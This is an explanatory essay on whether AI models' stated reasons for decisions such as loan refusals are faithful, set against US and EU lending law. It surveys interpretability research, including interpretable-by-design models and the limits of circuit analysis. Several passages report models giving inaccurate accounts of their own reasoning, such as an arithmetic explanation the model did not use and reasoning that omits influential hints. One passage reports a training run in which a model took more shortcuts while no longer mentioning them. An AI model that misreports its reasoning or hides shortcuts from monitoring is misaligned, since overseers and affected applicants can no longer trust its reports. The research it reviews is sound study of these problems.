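This would matter little if models' accounts of themselves were usually right. Anthropic has asked whether the steps Claude writes out are the ones it took or a plausible argument for a conclusion it had already reached. In one example, the researchers who traced the Dallas circuit also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated the total at about 92, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95.

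They then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. The graph showed nothing like this method. According to the researchers, the model learns to explain addition from explanations people have written, but it learns to add separately, by whatever method training produces.

This evidence covers one small model and one kind of sum, and many adults would also describe the school method after using a quicker one in their heads. But a model could easily give a similarly inaccurate explanation for refusing a loan. Its training data contain a great many refusal letters, which cite income, debts and length of employment. A model that had refused for some stranger reason would still be most likely to cite those factors. Carrying the 1 justifies the answer 95, and low income might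 justify the refusal, but European law asks for the procedure "actually applied".

The case is different when a model writes its reasoning before the answer, because the answer can then depend on what it wrote. Even so, the written reasoning often omits things that influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in about 39%.

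### Did the model use that?

Those models are now old, and the test only looked for failures to credit a hint the model had used. A model that credited every hint it saw would have scored perfectly. In *Did the Model Use That?* (October 2026), Zhou, Sang and colleagues tested newer models for this error and also for crediting hints the models had not used.

The researchers gave each model a question with a suggestion, such as a user's remark that the answer might be X. The model had to end its reply with a line naming any supplied information that its answer depended on, or "none". The researchers then removed the suggestion and asked the question four more times. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model answered X with it but at most once in the four attempts without it. They counted it as non-influential if the model did not answer X with it, or answered X at least three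 times without it. They left out the cases in between.

An omission is an influential suggestion that the final line fails to credit. A false attribution is a non-influential one that it does credit. The overall score, balanced accuracy, gives both errors the same weight:

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(P(\text{credited} \mid \text{influential}) + P(\text{not credited} \mid \text{non-influential})\Big)$$

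A model that always credits the suggestion scores 0.50, as does one that never credits it or one that guesses.

Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on 1,708 questions. Nine of them credited a suggestion that had influenced their answer in only 1% to 31% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 10% of cases and GPT-6.1-sol in 17%. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference, so users could learn very little from what it credited. These rates apply to a small share of answers, because frontier models are hard to sway. Wrong suggestions influenced answers at most 6% of the time on trivia and 12% on questions about common misconceptions. But an applicant who contests a decision is quite likely to suspect that something unusual happened in their case.

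Zhou and colleagues also found that training can reduce the problem. Their method, CREDIT, has a model answer questions that come with extra information, then uses the same removal test to find out what each answer depended on. It rewrites only the last line of each reply to match the result and trains the model on the corrected replies, with no human labeling. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, omissions fell from 100% to 14%, while false attributions rose from 1% to 14%, and balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86. The three other open models they trained reached 0.85 to 0.90, above all of the frontier models, which had no such training.

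The model could have achieved part of this by crediting the suggestion whenever its answer agreed with it. A better test counts only the answers that agreed, where this strategy doesn't help. On those answers, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.49 to 0.77. When the researchers instead trained it to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning, it scored 0.74 in the reasoning but 0.50 in the final answer. A bank that read the reasoning might therefore learn what had influenced the decision, but an applicant who received only the letter would not.

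This is the best evidence so far that a model's stated reasons could become useful, but the experiments were some way from real lending decisions. The trained models have 7 to 14 billion parameters, and each question has one short answer. A version trained only on users' suggestions became worse at reporting its dependence on other sources, such as search results. Training on four kinds of information carried over partly to new kinds, but hardly at all to notes in the system prompt, the deployer's standing instructions, where a bank would normally put its lending policy. The training didn't include such notes, so this may be easy to fix.

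The definition of influence would cause more trouble. Suppose an applicant has both a low income and a long employment gap, and the model would refuse on either ground alone. Removing just one would still leave a refusal, so under CREDIT's rule neither was influential, and a perfectly trained model would report that it had relied on neither. Regulation B would require both on the notice if both were principal reasons. Zhou and colleagues say their test measures whether the answer depends on something, not what the model drew on internally, and they advise using such statements in high-stakes settings only to supplement reruns.

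### When training rewards a clean explanation

Training can also make a model's account less honest, even by accident. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

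A bank might do something similar with good intentions. Its compliance staff could mark down every draft refusal that gave an embarrassing or doubtful reason, and the bank or its provider could use those marks to train the next version. The letters would improve, but judging by Google's figures, the decisions might still rest on the same factors, and the bank would have lost its easiest way of finding out. Human officers face the same pressure and soon learn which reasons head office dislikes, but someone outside head office can at least question them about it.

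### What would settle it

The factual half of the dispute could be tested, but nobody seems to have tested loan officers and frontier models the same way. Researchers could give both the same files, vary one item at a time, ask for the main reasons, and count omissions and false attributions by the same rule. An officer can't decide the same file afresh, so researchers would have to compare groups of officers who saw different versions. This would show how often officers are wrong about their reasons, but not always which officers are wrong. Researchers could also adapt the observer comparison from Morris and colleagues, checking whether a model predicts what its decision depended on better than a second model that has seen only the file and the outputs. If it doesn't, its account is no more than an informed guess, which the bank could also get from an outside observer.

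A good result for the models would not settle how much the law should require of them. Regulation B already requires a lender's reasons to be accurate whether a person or a model made the decision, so under that rule the experiment would bear directly on whether a bank can rely on the model's letter. The GDPR's right to an explanation applies only to automated decisions, so European legislators have chosen a double standard. Evidence that loan officers are also unreliable would be an argument for changing that law, but not a defence under it. Under either law, a bank that can rerun a file for a dollar or two will find it hard to explain why it relied on the model's stated reasons instead.

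## The view that these decisions belong to models built to be explainable

A bank could avoid having to check a frontier model's reasons by making the decision some other way. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should come from models that people can understand from the start. She objects to the usual practice of building a second, simpler model to imitate a complicated one and treating the imitation as an explanation. If the simpler model always matched the original, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the person who receives it cannot tell.

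That argument works best against explanations of a whole model, since a single refusal by a complicated model can still have a short, true explanation. Rudin's claim about accuracy matters more here. She calls it a myth that a readable model must predict less well, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and income. When such data is carefully prepared, simple models often do about as well as neural networks.

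One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 factors. A model with three rules about age, sex and earlier offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. Long questionnaires also create more chances for error. If staff mistype 1% of the answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers contain at least one mistake.

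But experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it isn't a neural network. Rudin thinks it would count as readable if its owner published it, so the comparison is better evidence against secrecy than against complicated models. The data in her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid is more like a loan file, because it included free-text repair tickets and cable accounts from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained far more from reading its models, finding errors in the data and trying again.

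### A score the applicant can read

For a loan, the readable model would probably be a points score. Lenders have long used these, but Rudin wants software to choose the factors and the points, by making this quantity as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f \text{ misclassifies case } i\right] + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f)$$

Here $f$ is a candidate score, $n$ is the number of past cases, $\text{size}(f)$ is the number of lines in the score, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each line. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the software adds a line only when doing so lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point.

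Suppose the bank's score has five lines and a pass mark of 60, and the refused applicant gets the following result (all the numbers are invented):

| Factor | Applicant | Points | Average points of applicants who only just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 2,400 euros | 14 | 16 | −2 |
| Time in current job | 5 months | 4 | 14 | −10 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 38% | 8 | 12 | −4 |
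| Missed payments in two years | None | 20 | 13 | +7 |
| Length of credit history | 9 years | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| **Total** | | **56** | **61** | **−5** |

Under Regulation B, a bank can't give a missed pass mark as the reason for a denial. Following the method in the official commentary, the bank reports the largest shortfalls, here time in the current job and debt payments, so the adverse action notice would list "length of employment" and "debt too high relative to income". Both reasons are true because the score depends only on what is in the table. The table also gives an exact counterfactual. If a year in the job earns 12 points instead of 4, the applicant would have passed with 64.

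The commentary also allows the bank to compare the applicant's scores with the averages for all applicants, though. If those averages were 20 points for income and 8 for time in the job, the applicant's income would be the larger shortfall, and the bank would list it first in the notice. A readable model shows exactly how much each factor contributed, but the bank still has to choose which comparison determines the principal reasons.

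The score also leaves out the applicant's letter, so someone who left work to care for a dying parent gets the same 4 points as someone who keeps losing jobs. A bank that wants to take the letter into account needs a system that can read it.

### Language models with readable parts

The company Guide Labs has tried to build a language model that is readable by design. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe the result, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. It is a diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of always writing from left to right. Before training it, the team had software label more than a trillion tokens of text with about 33,700 concepts. They then inserted a "concept module" between the model's last layer and the step that scores possible tokens. The module splits the vector $h$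 at that point into parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat{k}$, adds up the labelled concepts, each weighted by how active it is. The second, $\hat{u}$, does the same for roughly 100,000 concepts that the model develops in training, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The scoring step is linear, so the score of any token $y$ splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = W_y \cdot \hat{k} \;+\; W_y \cdot \hat{u} \;+\; W_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

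$W_y$ holds the learned numbers for that token. If the token were "refuse", software could calculate exactly how much an "employment gap" concept added to its score, much as in the table above.

Madsen and colleagues set two conditions for a faithful attribution, meaning a statement of how much each part contributed. They call one of them agreement: the attribution must predict what happens when somebody intervenes. If it credits "employment gap" with 2 points towards "refuse", removing that concept should lower the score by about 2. In symbols,

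$$\left|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y\right| \le \xi$$

where $\Delta \ell_y$ is the observed change, $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ is the predicted one, and $\xi$ is the error that the researchers will tolerate.

The other condition, validity, is that training must have prepared the model for the intervention. Blanking out a line of a loan file can give an ordinary model an input unlike anything in its training, and its output may change only for that reason. Steerling learns by filling in masked text, so masking a line is a fair test. An early version had no concept injections in its training, and when the researchers injected concepts into it, some of the rarer ones never became active, however strong the injection. Steering improved after the team added injections to the training.

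Steerling's finished base model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, about a tenth below the average of six open models of similar size, which scored between 48.2% and 67.3% and were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The version trained to follow instructions, which is closer to what a bank would use, was about a quarter below the average of five such models on a different set of tests. All of these competitors are far behind the current frontier. However, Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models across a thousandfold range of computing power, and found that the penalty from adding the concept module did not grow with scale. If that holds, a readable frontier model might be feasible, but Steerling, at 8 billion parameters, is far smaller than a frontier model.

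Steerling is also less readable than its equations suggest. After instruction training, the concept module accounted for 89% of the size of the token scores, but that figure combines the labelled concepts with ones the model found on its own. Researchers have to name the latter afterwards, and Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes doing so from the words each concept makes more likely. The module also explains only the last step, so it could show that "employment gap" raised the score of "refuse", but not how the layers below came to activate that concept or whether they had processed the letter correctly. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

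They also warn of concept leakage, in which a concept encodes more than its label describes, such as a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The concepts in the model, *Steerling-8B*, do affect its last step, because they are part of the sum that produces the token. A forum post about the model had raised the concern that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. But leakage could also make the model look more interpretable than it is, since an attribution can correctly measure a concept's contribution while the label misdescribes the concept. Checking correlations between features and concepts is a poor safeguard against this. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), sparse autoencoder features that each corresponded to no more than one concept still affected many concepts when researchers steered them.

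OpenAI has tried to simplify the computation itself. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small models on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

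The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it when every other component was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, another indicates which type it is, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the text.

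Another circuit averages over all the text so far to track how deeply lists are nested. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake, and it did, even in ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a new error is much better evidence of understanding than explaining outputs already seen.

But weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think these models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities, and would like to build one at the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020, mainly to study it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, reports that it is still difficult to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Even the small circuits are disputed. *Weight sparse circuits may be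 interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't match what the models compute.

### A language model that reads and a rule that decides

A bank can have readable decisions without waiting for either line of research. In a hybrid system, a frontier model reads the file and fills in a form with facts such as monthly income, months in the current job and the reason for any gap. A points score then decides from the form alone. This has the same general structure as the older classifiers that inspired Steerling's concept module:

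$$x \xrightarrow{\;\phi\;} c \xrightarrow{\;\psi\;} y$$

Here $x$ is the loan file, $\phi$ is the language model, $c$ is the completed form, $\psi$ is the points score and $y$ is the decision. Although the score is as readable as the table above, the extraction step, $\phi$, is as opaque as any other use of a frontier model.

Opacity does less harm when a model extracts facts, because most of its entries are either right or wrong. If it enters 5 months in the job instead of 15, the applicant can point out the mistake and send the employment contract, and nobody has to find out why the model misread the file. The bank can also require the model to cite a page and line for every entry, and have staff check a sample.

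If each entry had a 1% chance of error, about 18% of forms with 20 entries would still contain at least one mistake. The bank should send the completed form with the refusal letter so that the applicant can check the entries as well as the reasons. It should also produce the letter from a template, because a language model explaining the rule-based decision can introduce new errors.

The hybrid works much less well when an entry on the form requires a judgement. Suppose one entry is "stability of employment, from 1 to 5". The model might give a 2 because of an odd phrase in the letter or a general impression of the applicant, and the notice would then cite unstable employment. The rule would still be readable, but the model would have made the real decision when it filled in the form. A bank can reduce this risk by including only entries that two careful readers would fill in the same way,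 and by asking the model for each one separately without mentioning the loan, but the form then omits some of the useful information in the letter.

### What a readable rule can miss

Banks would use frontier models for the inputs that Rudin's accuracy claim does not cover, such as letters. A letter becomes structured data only after somebody decides which facts in it matter. The electrical grid project shows that people can sometimes do this with messy records. Lending is a favourable case because lenders have long experience of what predicts default, while hiring is probably harder. Even in lending, the form can record that an applicant was caring for a relative only if somebody thought to include that option. The bank could refer unexpected cases to an officer, but it would then need the officer's reasons.

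Staff may also use a general chatbot regardless of the bank's policy. An officer who can override the score, or fill in an entry by hand, could paste the file into a chatbot and follow its advice. The notice would then cite the official rule even though the chatbot's advice had decided the case, and the bank might have no record of the exchange, let alone the activations. It is unclear how often this happens in lending. But the same problem would undermine a policy that required mechanistic explanations from an approved model. A hybrid at least limits the ways a chatbot can affect the result, and the bank can log every override and compare every entry with the documents.

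A harder problem is that a model can be difficult to follow as a whole even when each of its parts is readable. A paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, discusses "interference weights", which appear to connect two features but do nothing useful because those features never occur together. These weights can obscure a computation even when every feature has a clear meaning. Weight-sparse training removes many connections, but the quotation-mark circuit still uses only 9 of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the model.

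Something similar can happen in a hybrid. If the language model often misses part of the income on payslips from small employers, the rule will refuse their staff for low income. Each refusal will come with a clear reason, but the bank will in effect have a policy against people who work for small firms. Someone would have to compare many files to notice the pattern.

A test on past loans could largely settle whether banks need frontier models to make these decisions. Researchers could take loans whose repayment history is known and predict defaults in three ways: with a points score based on the application form, with a hybrid, and with a frontier model that reads the whole file. They could then correct the extraction errors by hand and run the hybrid again. (A bank knows who repaid only among people it lent to, so it would also have to approve some borderline applicants at random.)

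If the hybrid came close to the frontier model's accuracy, there would be little reason to accept refusals that nobody can explain. Rudin suggests that the law could then forbid the black box, since an equally accurate readable model would exist. If the frontier model were still much more accurate after the corrections, the files would contain something useful that the form left out. The bank would have to identify it and add it to the form, or do without it, because good predictions do not excuse a lender from giving true reasons. Rudin's milder proposal would make such tests routine by requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are at the same task.

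## Whether a mechanistic account is true of the decision it explains

A bank may use a frontier model because no form can capture everything in an applicant's letter, but it still owes refused applicants true reasons. Suppose researchers produce a mechanistic account of one refusal and conclude that a gap in the applicant's employment led to it. Even if they are careful, their account may fail the European test, which requires it to describe the procedure "actually applied" to that applicant's file. The account may omit part of the computation, or other accounts may fit the model equally well. The reasons might change if the file were reworded, and a circuit found by studying the model on other files might not be the one it used on this file. There is now evidence on each of these problems, but nearly all of it comes from small models.

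### The part of the graph nobody can read

Attribution graphs have error nodes wherever the transcoders fail to reproduce what the model's layers did. The most recent measurements of how much this leaves out come from Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, who trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B, a model with 36 layers. For each layer, they calculated the fraction of variance unexplained:

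$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert y - \bar{y} \rVert^2\right]}$$

Here $y$ is the real output of the layer's MLP, $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's imitation, and $\bar{y}$ is the average output. A perfect copy scores 0. Their best version left 27% unexplained, averaged over the layers, and one closer to Anthropic's 2025 recipe left 32%. The errors are worst in the middle of the model. When every layer had the same number of active features, the unexplained share was 5% to 12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. The new method lowered the figures for layers 15 to 19 by less than two percentage points.

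What an imperfect copy leaves out matters only if it affects the output, and two other scores measure that. The completeness score is the average share of each node's incoming influence that does not come from error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that matter more for the output, and it was 0.902. The replacement score is the share of influence that runs all the way from the prompt to the output token through features alone, and it was 0.617. The second score is lower because losses accumulate along a path. If each step keeps 90% of the influence, a path of five steps keeps about 59%.

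On 100 prompts for which the model had predicted the right next token, about 38% of the influence on the output came from error nodes. Regulation B requires a lender to give only the principal reasons, so an incomplete graph might be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the graph traces 30% of the influence on "refuse" to the employment gap, 15% to low income and 17% to other things. The bank cannot tell from the graph what makes up the remaining 38%. If it consists of hundreds of trivial influences, the employment gap is the main reason. If most of it is further influence from income, a notice that puts the gap first is wrong.

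Larger transcoders reduce the unexplained share only slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features per layer lowers it by about 11%, and doubling the number active at once lowers it by about 9%. If the trend held far beyond the sizes they tested, halving the unexplained share by adding features alone would take about 75 times as many. They did not train larger transcoders because of the cost. Having more features active at once would also make each graph harder to read.

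Researchers can avoid error nodes by building the graph from the model's own neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that a graph that includes all the neurons has a replacement score of 1. With 10 to 100 active units, which is closer to what people can use, one family of transcoders scored higher than neurons and another did not. At present, a graph cannot be both complete and short.

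Even a score of 1 would leave out attention, because Hanna and Ameisen, like others, hold the attention patterns constant when they draw a graph. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* says that freezing these parts makes the model linear around one input, and that the graph holds for that input only.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025), a January 2025 review by more than two dozen researchers from companies, non-profits and universities, concluded that the field had "considerable distance to cover" before making satisfactory progress on most of its goals. The review defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. It also treats describing what a component does and testing that description as separate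 steps.

The review is nearly two years old, and attribution graphs have improved since, but its distinction between research aims has dated less. A refused applicant wants to know why a model made one decision. Sharkey and colleagues associate that question, which they phrase as "Why did my model make this particular decision?", with earlier research that estimated how much each input mattered. In their history, mechanistic interpretability grew out of a different question, how a model solves a general class of problems.

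### Forty-five thousand readings of one small network

Even if better transcoders got rid of the error nodes, the bank would still need the right account, and the usual tests may not be able to identify it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit instead of searching for a likely one.

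Researchers often find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues ran each part of the network by itself and found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to read every neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", and found about 536 readings per circuit that were consistent with the neurons' activations, or 45,543 in all.

Other researchers start from an algorithm that the network might be using and look for the neurons that carry it out. The standard test is to change an intermediate value inside the network and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The team tried just two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of matching an algorithm to neurons that passed perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

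A bank's model could easily contain something like "exclusive or". Suppose it flags a file if the payslips show a salary ($P$) or the bank statements do ($S$), but not if both do. There are at least two ways to compute this:

$$(P \wedge \neg S) \vee (S \wedge \neg P) \qquad \text{or} \qquad (P \vee S) \wedge \neg (P \wedge S)$$

In the left-hand formula, the model checks for payslips that the statements don't support and for income that has no payslip. In the right-hand formula, it checks whether there is any evidence of a salary and then whether that evidence is complete. The two formulas give the same result for every file, so no edit to the file can distinguish them. But an applicant whose letter was based on the first might have to answer a suspicion of forged payslips, while one whose letter was based on the second would only need to send another document.

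Méloux and colleagues tested networks with only a handful of neurons. They accept that the problem might disappear in larger models, but think that anyone who expects this should show why. Their evidence on size is mixed. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one. But the number fell when a network had to compute several functions at once, at least up to four functions. A frontier model uses its neurons for a vast number of tasks, so it may have fewer alternative readings than its size suggests.

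Another reply is that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. Physicists, for example, successfully use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This is a good answer for an engineer but a worse one for a court that has to decide which procedure the bank actually applied.

Still, the law doesn't require most of the detail on which these readings differ. They all describe a network whose output depends on both inputs. Similarly, if every account of the refusal that survives testing includes the employment gap as a main factor, the bank can cite the gap in its letter without knowing which neurons produced the refusal. Non-uniqueness is therefore a smaller problem for an American notice, which only lists factors, than for a European explanation of procedure and principles.

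Stricter tests might also reduce the number of competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an account to justify leaving out the components it ignores and to pass several different kinds of test. In their experiments, preferring the smallest circuit was not enough to single out one explanation.

### Two wordings of one file

An applicant could write "I left my job to care for my mother" or "I gave up my job to look after my mother". The facts are the same, and ideally the reasons for refusal would be too. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tested how far rewording can change the features that sparse autoencoders and transcoders find. It used five open model families and three degrees of rewording. The mildest replaced one word with a synonym, the next replaced every content word before the word under study, and the last used a language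 model to rephrase the sentence.

They compared the 20 most active features before and after, using the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The index is the number of features that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either. If 10 of the 20 features survive, the lists share 10 of 30 distinct features, so the index is 0.33. The table gives the overlap at the worst layer of each model.

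| Model and tool | One synonym | All synonyms | Rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B, autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
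| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

An index of 0.27 means that only 8 or 9 of the top 20 features remained, so a single synonym changed most of the list for the GPT-2 autoencoder. An index of 0.62 means that about 15 remained. After a full rephrasing, about 2 remained for the GPT-2 autoencoder.

These figures overstate what an ordinary rewording would do. In each sentence, Ladner and Althoff chose the word with the most dictionary meanings, where features are most likely to shift. They recorded the activations at that word for all the paraphrases, drew a box around them, and had software search the box for the point whose features overlapped least with the original's. That point need not correspond to any sentence a person could write. Their main example is a question about how someone could "culture" a sample with laboratory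 equipment, and one allowed change replaces "someone" with "somebody". The search pushed all four biology features out of the top eight, but that swap alone may well have left them in.

The researchers point out that the model also changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the one-synonym paraphrases. A truthful account should change when the model's computation changes, so some of the instability comes from the model rather than the tools.

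To separate the two, they checked how closely each tool keeps up with the model when the input shifts. They used formal verification, which proves a limit for every point in a region instead of testing a sample of points. For a transcoder, the limit is the smallest $\delta$ they could prove such that

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(h) - \text{TC}(h) \rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in the region}$$

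where $h$ is the layer's input, $\text{TC}(h)$ is the transcoder's output, and the double bars pick out the largest error in any one entry. In GPT-2, the gap between tool and model widened in the later layers, where decisions take their final form.

Training can narrow the gap. Retraining GPT-2's autoencoder at one layer to reduce the proven limit lowered it by about 90%. It also cut the number of active features from about 74 to 14 and slightly reduced accuracy on the original sentences. But only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features could be proven to survive every change within the region. The true number may be higher, since a proof gives only a minimum. The paper suggests that the model's own fragility is a likely cause of the remaining gap.

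It matters a great deal to the bank whether the rewording changed the model's reasons or only the tool's report of them. If the model refuses both versions of the letter for the same reason but the tool reports different features, the bank may send different explanations to two applicants in the same position, and at least one is probably false. The bank could guard against this by rewording each file several times and reporting only the reasons that persist. But if the model did react to the phrase "gave up my job", the persistent reasons are the wrong ones to report. The phrase was the reason for this refusal, however embarrassing that is for the bank, and the applicant has a strong interest in learning that a synonym would have helped.

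### From the cases researchers choose to the cases a bank gets

Drawing a graph for every refusal is expensive, so a bank would like to study some refusals, find the circuit behind them and use it to explain the rest. Whether this works depends on whether the model handles similar cases in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this on four tasks that researchers often study, with three models of up to 8 billion parameters. They wrote 32 variants of the tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the subject matter but not what the model had to do. They found a circuit for each variant, and then tried it on the others. The score was

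$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one. $G$ is the whole model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit working normally, and $\varnothing$ is the model with the circuit's parts disabled as well. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means that it achieves nothing.

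In 43 of 136 pairs of task variants, each variant's circuit worked on the other. In 86 pairs, only one variant's circuit worked on the other, and in 7 neither did. In one task, the model reads a list of objects and the boxes they are in, then has to say what a certain box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A loan file also lists employers or debts, and an explanation of how the model handled the first employer might not hold for the last.

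A circuit can also score well when it combines several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues put addition problems and box questions in one dataset and looked for a single circuit. The circuit found from addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the one found from the boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition, so the model evidently handles the two tasks in different ways. But the combined circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as well as the two specialised ones. A bank that looked for "the refusal circuit" in a thousand refusals might likewise find one with an excellent score that combined several reasons, only one of which applied to any given person.

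One proposed remedy is to sort the examples by which parts of the model each one uses, and then find a circuit for each group. This separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In the less clear-cut pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones.

A circuit can be necessary for a decision without being the reason for it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied six tasks and five models. Circuits made of large components, such as attention heads, were much the same from one example to the next. But disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy about as much as disabling another task's circuit, which suggests that many tasks rely on these components. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific to their task but varied much more between examples. So if researchers disabled an "employment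 gap" circuit and the refusal went away, they might only have damaged the model's ability to read letters.

Because findings transfer poorly from one case to another, the bank would have to analyse every refusal separately. An account drawn from the applicant's own file, such as an attribution graph, could still be true.

How often would such an analysis succeed on files nobody had chosen for the purpose? Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, come closest to an answer. They collected 926 failures by small models on benchmarks of instruction following, mathematics, coding and multi-step tasks, the last with inputs of about 12,000 tokens on average. For each, they tried to explain why the model had chosen a wrong token over a right one, by tracing the difference between the two scores:

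$$\Delta \ell = \ell(\text{chosen token}) - \ell(\text{better token})$$

The method suits refusals fairly well, since the applicant wants to know why the model wrote "refuse" and not "approve". It also handles inputs about as long as a loan file, because it traces influence between whole positions in the text without using named features.

Only about a fifth of the failures were usable, from 17% of the multi-step tasks to 41% of the mathematics problems. For the rest, the researchers usually could not find a single token that would have corrected the answer. Most of the usable failures had a visible explanation, but many of those in mathematics did not. Often the model had given too little weight to something important. For example, one model told not to use commas gave very little weight to the word "commas" before writing one. In further experiments, masking about two of the highest-scoring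 input tokens was typically enough to change the model's choice, which gave the explanations some causal support.

A loan decision should be easier to analyze in one way, because "refuse" and "approve" are an obvious pair to compare, and the bank doesn't have to know whether the refusal was a mistake. But this helps little if the model's written reasoning has already settled the recommendation. Tan and colleagues turned off such reasoning for three of their four benchmarks, partly because it complicates the analysis.

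### What small models can show

Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and GPT-2 dates from 2019. Researchers outside the large companies work on such models because the weights are public and the experiments are affordable. The results are therefore better evidence about the methods than about how a frontier model would behave.

Some of the problems may be milder in frontier models. A stronger model should be less likely to change its answer because of a synonym, so its features should change less too. Tan and colleagues found that larger models corrected many of the smaller model's errors, and gave more weight to the instructions in the prompt when they did. If that continues, the reasons behind a frontier model's decisions may be closer to ones people would recognise.

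Other problems are likely to get worse as models grow. A larger model represents more concepts and has more layers for a transcoder to imitate, and the part of a cross-layer transcoder that writes to later layers grows with the square of the number of layers. Stability shows no clear trend with model size. Gemma 2 2B is the largest model in Ladner and Althoff's table and GPT-2 is the smallest. With one synonym, Gemma's autoencoder was the most stable and GPT-2's the least, but the order was reversed for transcoders.

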